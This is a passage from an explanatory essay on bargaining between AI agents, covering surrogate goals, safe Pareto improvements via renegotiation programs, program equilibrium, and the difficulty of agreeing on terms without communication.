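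The agenda's answer to the first worry is to accept only if the other side demands the same as it would have if you hadn't taken part. That may not be enough, because someone might demand 60% of a pie whether or not you take part, but would have demanded only 50% if he had known in advance that you wouldn't. Researchers disagree about whether this should matter. If it should, surrogate goals have to come before any other bargaining commitments, so that whoever sets the demands still has something to lose.

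DiGiovanni and colleagues address all three worries for players who submit programs. Each program first works out what the players' ordinary programs would do. If the result would be wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry out that improvement. Otherwise they do what the ordinary programs would have done. For example, the two AI assistants could agree to meet in slot 3 whenever their demands clashed, which would give each client 1 instead of 0.

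The paper shows that, under certain assumptions, each player will be willing to renegotiate at least to the point where it gets its lowest payoff from any efficient outcome. For the assistants, the efficient outcomes are the first two slots, and the lower payoff from these is 1. A client who accepts slot 3 after a clash does no worse than if he had given in completely, so he gives up no bargaining power. This holds only if he believes that others won't punish him for being willing to renegotiate, and if the programs can read each other exactly.

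### Bargaining without contact

Distant agents can't inspect each other's code, hold each other to a contract or exchange money. Nash's calculation might still describe what two updateless agents would settle on, if each knew that the other would follow through. The punishment would have to be something the threatener could do where it is, such as making things that the other agent hates. But Nash also assumes that both bargainers know the disagreement point, and distant agents may have different beliefs about what each would do without a deal.

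A threat-free starting point needs no messages or enforcer. If two agents worked out the ROSE value, they could arrive at the same terms independently. Each would still need some reason to think the other was using it. If the ROSE value allowed several solutions, they might also choose different ones.

Program equilibrium applies best to agents that can simulate each other or prove things about each other's decisions. They can make punishment depend on what the other would do, much as submitted programs can. But having many possible equilibria is a bigger problem for them, since they can't talk about which one to choose.

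Most safe Pareto improvements require something distant agents lack. The written version of Chicken requires payments and a joint commitment, and the renegotiation programs require each player to know how the other's program would have responded to different programs. The Center on Long-Term Risk is investigating whether surrogate goals could require less, because a threatener might only need to check that the agent has the new goal.

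Even that is difficult without contact, because a distant threatener would have to predict which goal the other agent had chosen, and it would have no reason to guess a platinum sphere 42.82 cm across. Baumann notes that agents who can't communicate may need a focal point, a choice that stands out to each of them independently. An updateless agent could treat threats against such a goal as seriously as threats against its real ones. But if the threatener failed to predict this, it would still threaten what the agent really cared about, and a failed threat would do as much damage as before.
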